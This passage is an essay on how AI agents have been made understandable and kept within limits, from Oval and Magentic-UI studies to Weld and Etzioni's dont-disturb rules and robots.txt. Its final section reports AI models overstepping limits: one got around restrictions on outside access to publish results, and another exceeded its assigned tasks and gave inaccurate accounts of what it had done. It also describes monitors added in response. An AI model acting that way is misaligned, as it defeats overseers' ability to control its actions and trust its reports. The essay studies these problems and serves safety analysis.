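Two of Malone's own programs are examples of this. *The information lens* (Malone, Grant and Turbak, 1986) described a system that helped people in an organisation share and filter messages. Computers of the time could not understand ordinary prose well enough to sort it, so the Information Lens offered senders templates with separate fields. It could then apply simple if-then rules to the fields. Users edited the templates and rules by direct manipulation.

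Oval was a more general program in which people could build many applications for working together, including mail sorting. In *Experiments with Oval*, Malone, Lai and Fry (1992) used it to recreate most of the Information Lens. To make an agent, the user filled in a form with the folder to watch, the event that should start the agent (such as new mail arriving), and a list of rules. Each rule described a type of message and the action to take on it, such as moving it to a folder. One example agent had three rules, for messages from important people, urgent messages, and messages to a project called Sky.

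For an agent this simple, a visible rule addresses all three of Erickson's problems. A user who wonders why a message moved can open the agent and read the rule. The user can also tell from the rule what will happen to the next such message, and can edit the rule to change that.

Oval also handled some changes that the user had not made. If a colleague sent a newer version of a shared item, such as a task description, Oval pointed existing links to the new version and stored the old one. It notified the user of the change and let the user undo it in specific cases. This was a small working example of the notice and reversal that Norman requested two years later.

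Even when users can read an agent's rules, the rules become harder to understand as their number grows. To reproduce the Coordinator, a commercial program for keeping track of requests and promises, Malone and colleagues needed 14 agents with 47 rules, which sorted messages into 23 folders. Anyone could read each rule, but 47 rules form 1,081 pairs, and both rules in any pair might apply to the same message. Suppose one rule moves everything from the boss to one folder and another moves everything about Project Sky to a different one. A user looking for the boss's message about Project Sky can't tell from either rule alone where it went. Users therefore need a record of which rule acted on which message, as well as the list of rules.

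Rules also don't show what they left out. The original Information Lens had a second kind of agent that ran on a server and selected messages for a user from a stream that senders had addressed to "Anyone". The user could read the selected messages, but would have had to look through the whole stream to find out what the agent had missed.

Malone and colleagues showed that Oval's building blocks could reproduce several well-known programs, but they did not formally test whether ordinary people could use them. Up to six people in their group had used Oval on and off for about two years. The researchers expected many users to make only minimal changes to applications that others had built. Those users would be reading someone else's rules, which is harder than reading their own.

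### When the rules are too complex to show

Erickson considered glass boxes a valid approach but doubted that they would always work. DowQuest's relevance formula was so complex that describing it would probably be futile, and letting users adjust its settings would probably be disastrous. He suggested encouraging people to put up with poor first results until they reached the better ones, and giving them a "fictional" model that would set the right expectations without exposing them to the program's full complexity.

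This conflicts less than it seems to with Norman, who wanted the model to depict an agent's capabilities and actions accurately. A model can be false about how a program works and still be right about what it can do. Erickson borrowed an example from the interface designer Brenda Laurel. If an agent appears as a dog, people may expect it to fetch the electronic newspaper, but they won't expect it to have opinions about the news. People know the program isn't a dog, but the picture still keeps their expectations suitably low.

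A simple, true description of DowQuest was that it looks for articles that share unusual words with the user's question, so users should expect a mixed first list and pick the best articles from it. This leaves out nearly all the mathematics, but users learn from it what to do and what not to expect. Presenting DowQuest as a librarian who reads each question would be a harmful fiction. Users might then add "but nothing about air traffic" and receive more articles on air traffic, because the program searches for the words without understanding the request.

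The fictional model can mislead users even when the designer means well, because they can't tell which parts are simplified and which are invented, and so can't judge when to stop relying on it. Sellers benefit from fictions that make a product look more capable, and Friedman and Nissenbaum listed misrepresenting a system as one way to undermine user autonomy. Erickson observed that people normally think about their work, and think about the model only when something goes wrong. A fiction that describes only normal operation will therefore fail when they need it.

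Erickson also proposed a way to help users understand agents without explaining the full algorithm or relying on a fiction. He wanted to keep objects such as documents and folders passive and put all adaptive functionality into agents that look different. People know what to expect of documents and folders on a screen because these stay where the user puts them. If some folders could also grab documents or move by themselves, users would no longer know what any icon might do. Every agent would offer the same few ways to find out what it will notice, what actions it will take, what it knows and where it is. Users could learn these once, as they learn to open and close a folder, and use them even with an agent whose inner workings they would need statistics to understand.

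### Magentic-UI

A Microsoft research group has built several of these ideas into Magentic-UI, an experimental program whose AI agents browse the web, write and run code, and work with files. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program involves the user at each stage.

Before it starts, the program shows its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or type a request for changes, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. For example, if the plan for buying a Microsoft laptop charger is to look on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells that charger can change it. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain sentences over computer programs, which are more flexible, because users find sentences easier to understand.

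While Magentic-UI's agents work, the user sees a description of each action next to a live view of the browser, and can pause the work or take over the browser. The system requires approval for actions it classes as irreversible, such as uploading a file. At the end it gives an answer, and the user can review the actions and screenshots that led to it.

This covers much of Norman's list, so its results with users usefully test his proposals. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with twelve people each. In the first, employees of a large technology firm who already knew about agents ran three tasks at once.

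| Task | Finished attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The only failure in the pizza task happened because a participant trusted the log. The participant had added two side dishes to the order, and the log listed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

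Participants could see the whole record but found it long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants had only an hour and were running several tasks at once, which may have made them less careful than they would be with their own money. But people would normally run other tasks while using such a program, too.

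Four participants wanted to return to the step where an error occurred, correct it, and have the agent continue from there. For a long task, this would be better than undoing everything, provided the later steps had not already changed something outside the program.

In the second study, the team tried three shorter ways to present a finished task. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, and for some tasks the team also counted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

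| Display | What it emphasised | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | What the task required and what the agent had assumed | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

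Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' reasons are more informative. Six of the twelve said at some point that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that he or she would have done much the same. A sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong number, and the flowchart drew attention to the sequence. Norman wanted users to be able to trace an agent's actions, but this seems to help only if they also check what each step produced.

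The specification display addressed this by listing decisions that the user might not know the agent had made. For instance, when making a calculation about museum passes, the agent might assume that the family would bring no guests. Participants praised these lists, and one valued the display because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other two displays suggested more confidence than the result justified.

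The team then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and compared it with the existing one. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not consider meaningful. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a worthwhile gain in accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the existing interface, by 0.85 standard deviations. Norman's plan to reassure users risks the same effect, making them more confident even when they have overlooked a mistake.

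Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also warn that users can't rely on an AI system's written explanation of how it reached an answer, because the explanation may not match the actual process.

The second study used runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer of these errors. Better models won't settle every case, because people often hadn't decided what they wanted before they saw a result. The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. An agent that made no mistakes would still have had to ask them which price to use, or show which one it had chosen.

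## Limiting what an agent may do without permission

Reviewing an agent's work afterward can't bring back a file if the agent has destroyed the only copy. Norman wanted agents to get explicit permission before doing anything expensive or unwanted, but an agent whose user is away must either wait or know which actions are off limits. In Kasbah, owners set such a limit by entering the lowest price their agents could accept. One number was enough because those agents could only trade. Etzioni and Weld's softbot could send mail, copy files between computers and delete them, so it needed limits on many kinds of action.

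### Why a correct plan can do damage

In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) compared the softbot to a hotel concierge, who takes a guest's request and works out how to meet it. The softbot used software commands much as a robot uses its arms and cameras. Some commands, such as `mail` and `lpr` (which prints files), changed things, while others, such as `ls` (which lists files), gathered information.

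As in the search for Mitchell's address, the softbot's planner worked back from the goal through subgoals, using hand-written descriptions of what each command required and changed. The softbot often had to act before it could finish planning. When a user asked for every technical report by a certain researcher that wasn't already stored locally, the softbot had to find the researcher's computer, list the reports there and check which ones the user already had before it could plan the transfers.

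Etzioni and Weld noted that modern planning algorithms are provably sound, meaning that any plan they produce will achieve its goal under certain stated assumptions. But several plans may achieve the same goal with different side effects, which are changes the user did not ask for. Suppose a user asks the softbot to reduce disk use below 90 percent. The softbot could follow a correct plan and still delete irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source text of the user's scientific papers, without first copying them to tape.

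Etzioni and Weld thought the greatest danger came from the softbot's ability to plan. Someone who gives the softbot a goal describes only the result and lets the program choose which files to delete, whereas someone who types a delete command makes that choice themselves.

Their main work on this problem took its name from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Asimov's robots must put this law before any order. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, wanted a version of "harm" that a program could check quickly. They rejected several approaches:

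- A utility function would give every state of the world a value, so that the agent could weigh damage against benefit, as Horvitz's rule later did. But the agent would then have to look for the best plan, and in the worst case it would have to examine them all. With five choices at each of ten steps, there are nearly ten million plans.
- The agent could prove that each action is harmless before taking it, using a general logic of time. This would also take too much computation.
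- Engineers could build safe reactions into an agent that doesn't plan. They would have to do this again for every goal, and for every user with a different idea of harm.

Weld and Etzioni settled for an agent that accepts any plan that achieves the goal without breaking any of a list of rules. Such rules can express less than a utility function can, but they could be added to planning programs that already existed.

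### Conditions the agent must never break

The stricter of their two kinds of rule is dont-disturb(*C*), which forbids the agent to make the condition *C* false. To protect files that have no backup, a user would write:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and *f* stands for any file. So each file either has a copy on tape or still exists on the disk.

The exact definition compares the world at each step with the world at the start. Let *W*₀ describe the world when the agent receives its request, and *W*ⱼ the world after its *j*th action. Let θ be a substitution, which replaces *f* with the name of a particular file. A plan of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every θ:

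if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ

The symbol ⊨ means that the condition follows from the description. Any file that met the condition at the start must therefore still meet it after every action, so the agent can't delete a file and restore it later.

The agent doesn't have to fix violations that existed before it started. Suppose a rule says that nobody else may read Gore's files, but one of them was already readable. The agent must not expose any of the others, but it can leave that one as it is. The rules therefore can't contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. A user can even protect both a condition and its opposite, in which case the agent must leave that condition unchanged.

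A dont-disturb rule overrides a direct order. If the softbot can reduce disk use only by deleting valuable files that it can't back up, it should refuse the request.

### Repairing the plan for the disk

The planner applies the rules while it is still choosing commands, before it deletes anything. In the disk example, it goes through these steps:

1. The planner looks for a command that would free space and considers `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a file called paper.tex.
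2. It looks up the command's effects and finds ¬isa(paper.tex, file). The symbol ¬ means "not", so paper.tex will no longer exist.
3. It compares this effect with the rule. The rule requires a tape copy or a file on the disk. After the deletion, only a tape copy could satisfy it. The planner's test, which Weld and Etzioni call *violation*, therefore returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex). The command breaks the rule if paper.tex isn't on tape.
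4. The planner tries to repair the plan. Here it can make written.to.tape(paper.tex) a new subgoal.
5. It finds a command that copies paper.tex to tape and places it before the deletion. It tests the effects of this command against the rules too.

The finished plan copies the file and then deletes it. If the softbot has no tape drive, it drops the deletion and looks for another way to free space, such as compressing files.

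Weld and Etzioni gave the planner four ways to respond when a command could break a rule. The table gives an example of each for a nearly full disk.

| Response | When the planner can use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | The softbot deletes a temporary file that it created during the same job |
| Confront | The effect happens only in certain circumstances, which the planner can prevent | Moving a file to another disk would overwrite a file with the same name, so the softbot first makes sure there isn't one |
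| Evade | The rule allows an alternative, which the planner can make true | The softbot copies paper.tex to tape before deleting it |
| Refuse | None of the other responses works | The softbot leaves paper.tex alone and looks for another way to free space |

The test is quick. Its running time grows with the number of a command's effects multiplied by the number of parts in the rule, so five effects and a two-part rule need about ten comparisons. The change in total planning time is harder to predict. Each refusal leaves fewer plans to consider, which may speed up the search. But if the easy plans break a rule, the planner may search much longer for a safe one, or never stop.

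### Tidiness, thrift and vigilance

An agent that obeys every dont-disturb rule is "safe" in Weld and Etzioni's sense. For many conditions, such a rule would be too strict. A softbot that searches compressed mail files has to uncompress them first, and the user only wants them compressed again afterwards. For this they defined a weaker rule, restore(*C*), as in restore(compressed(*f*)). With *G* for the user's goal and *W*ₙ for the world after the last action, a plan satisfies the rule if, for every θ:

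if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ then (*W*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ)

Under a restore rule, an agent may violate a condition while it works but must make it hold again by the end, unless the user's goal requires otherwise. If a user asks for an uncompressed file, for example, the agent should deliver one even if a restore rule would otherwise have it compress the file again. Restore rules therefore rank below the user's request, unlike dont-disturb rules, which rank above it.

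Weld and Etzioni called an agent that respects all its restore rules "tidy". It plans in two phases. First it finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring any mess the plan makes. Then it adds a cleanup goal to reverse each effect that would break a restore rule. If the goal is to print a compressed file, the first phase produces "uncompress, print" and the second adds "compress". The agent has to check the cleanup actions as well, because cleaning a kitchen counter can put crumbs on a clean floor.

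If the planner can't achieve a cleanup goal, it gives up that goal and tries the next. This can leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided. Suppose the softbot can print on either of two printers, but using one changes a setting that only an administrator can change back. The first phase ignores tidiness, so it might pick that printer, and the second phase doesn't reconsider the choice. Weld and Etzioni could have made the planner go back and reconsider, but that risked an exhaustive search. They reported that the problem did not arise in the cases they examined, because most actions in kitchens and on computers are easy to reverse.

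A "thrifty" agent limits its use of valuable resources. Weld and Etzioni pointed out that making an omelette means breaking some eggs, and the question is how many. They suggested marking a resource with a min-consume rule, which tells the agent to use as little of it as possible. But the agent may have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least, and they had rejected utility functions because of this same problem.

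Vigilance, the last of Weld and Etzioni's four qualities, corresponds to the second half of Asimov's law. A vigilant agent stops people from harming themselves, as a program does in a small way when it asks whether they want to delete all their files. Weld and Etzioni considered adding a name to each rule. A rule with "self" would restrict the agent, and one with "Sam" would have the agent clean up after Sam and try to stop him from breaking the rule.

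They saw several objections to this. The agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, so it might undo something he wanted, or tidy up while he was still working. They expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying. An agent might also spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent and neglect useful work.

### What the rules leave out

Weld and Etzioni said they were not claiming to have found the right way to formalize the First Law, and they called their paper "a call to arms". In a companion article of July 1994, they described the ideas as preliminary and not yet implemented. The definitions and the planning method are precise, but neither paper tests them on users' files.

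The rules protect only what someone has thought to list. The tape rule wouldn't stop the softbot from archiving and deleting a paper an hour before its author had to submit it, or from stopping another user's program because that program was filling the disk. A user could forbid changes to any file, but then the softbot couldn't compress files. Writing a good set of rules takes the same foresight that Maes and Kozierok thought users lacked when writing rules to sort mail.

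The agent must also predict everything its commands will do. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable effect. They required the description of each command to list every change it makes. If deleting a file with `rm` stops a program that needs it, and the description omits this, the planner will find no violation.

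The safety rules assumed a static world and complete information, and the softbot had neither. Its planner gathered missing facts as it went, but the rules did not yet allow for this. The definition of dont-disturb also fails to protect a file that a colleague on a shared computer saves after the softbot has started. The file didn't exist in *W*₀, so "disavow" would let the softbot delete it. Weld and Etzioni considered these two assumptions the most important ones to relax.

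Finally, a strict rule can block useful work because it applies no matter how much is at stake. If a full disk is about to stop a whole department from receiving mail, and the only file the softbot could delete is an obsolete draft with no backup, it still may not delete the draft. Weld and Etzioni asked whether an agent could handle such trade-offs without the heavy computation that a utility function needs, and left the question open.

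From about 2016, researchers returned to the problem of side effects, this time in systems that learn by trial and error. They tried penalising unnecessary changes so that nobody would have to list every change to avoid.

### Rules for robots on the web

Weld and Etzioni wrote rules for one user's agent, but the robots of the early web affected people who had never asked for them. These programs, also called wanderers or spiders, moved from page to page by following links. In 1993 and 1994, according to GNU's *Introduction to RES*, some robots swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others triggered scripts with side effects, such as voting. Robots follow links only to retrieve pages, so voting is the kind of effect a planner would miss if nobody had included it in the command's description.

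Martijn Koster ran a server that robots often visited, and kept a public list of active ones. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (1993), he began by asking programmers to consider whether they needed a robot. He asked those who did to name the robot and give their e-mail address with each request, test it on their own servers first, and keep a log. He also wanted them to be able to suspend it or make it skip a site.

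Much of his advice was about what Weld and Etzioni called thrift. He wrote that fetching one page a minute from a server was a lot better than one a second, and that one every five minutes was better still. A robot copying a site of 10,000 pages would take almost three hours at one page a second, about a week at one a minute and about five weeks at one every five minutes. It could rotate among many servers so that it didn't sit idle between requests to the same one. In a message to a web mailing list, a contributor who signed himself Dan reported that a colleague had needed only a few hours to make a spider visit each site no more than once a minute.

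Koster also advised people to run a robot only while they were present, and to suspend it before going away for the weekend, because nobody else could fix it if it caused trouble. This would give up part of what makes an agent useful, the freedom to do something else or go home while it works. Koster accepted the delay because he saw no reason for a program to hurry.

His other proposal let website owners set their own limits. Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, described a simple text file on the server that lists areas robots should avoid. A well-behaved robot reads the file first and stays out of those areas. The owners, whose property is at risk, know which parts of their site a robot could disrupt, and the robot's programmer usually doesn't. Koster (1996), in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, explained that the design deliberately required no new network protocol and no changes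 to servers.

The robots.txt file was simple, which made it easy to adopt but also easy to ignore. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* warned that the standard was unofficial and unenforced, with no guarantee that all robots would use it. In 1994, David Eichmann, who built an early spider, proposed a code of ethics for web agents that also depended on the goodwill of the people who ran them.

Voluntary compliance worked fairly well at first. By July 1994, Koster reported, most robots in operation supported the file or soon would. Few people wrote robots then, and many of them read the same mailing lists, where a badly behaved robot could damage its author's reputation. But Koster had already encountered someone who deliberately got around barriers to show how hard it was to limit access to the web. A planner that checks each command against dont-disturb rules would have stopped its own agent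 from doing this, but nobody could make another person install one.

### Agents that exceed their scope in 2026

Recent agents can take on far more varied work than the softbot, and their developers still have trouble keeping them within limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During an internal test, OpenAI instructed it to share its results only within the company, but the instructions for the public project it was working on were to submit results openly. The model followed the project's instructions and got around restrictions on outside access to do so, where earlier models had given up.

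OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own work. Under a restore rule, the withdrawal might count as a successful cleanup because the submission was no longer open, but it could not undo what the participants had learned.

In Weld and Etzioni's design, an agent that fails at one plan can safely try others because it tests every new action against the same rules. OpenAI's model also kept trying, but its instructions were not a test that every action had to pass. The company found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, whereas a planner that stores its rules as formulas doesn't lose them.

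OpenAI paused access to the model and changed its safeguards. It built tests from the failures it had observed and trained the model to keep instructions in mind. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. The company's reason was that every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve. A dont-disturb rule would catch such a sequence only if someone had described the harmful result beforehand.

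When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was assessing its own system on a small set of cases, some of which may have gone differently when replayed.

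Results on tests of scope can also improve with one model and worsen with the next. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorized scope. Fast Company Middle East reported the company's figures from a test with difficult or impossible tasks. Sol exceeded its limits in 48.2 percent of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the released product, while Astra did so in none. A score of zero doesn't rule out occasional failures.

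In September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for instructions.

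Jain also described a trade-off, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). A model should stay within its scope, but it should also avoid "laziness" and keep working when a task becomes difficult. A similar conflict arose in Weld and Etzioni's planner whenever a rule excluded the easiest plan, and they always gave the rule priority. They could do this because each rule specified an exact condition. "Scope" is much vaguer, so a model has to judge whether an obstacle is a difficulty to overcome or a limit to respect.

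In some tests, the unreleased model also did not accurately disclose what it had done, so a user who relied on its account might not have found out that it had gone too far.
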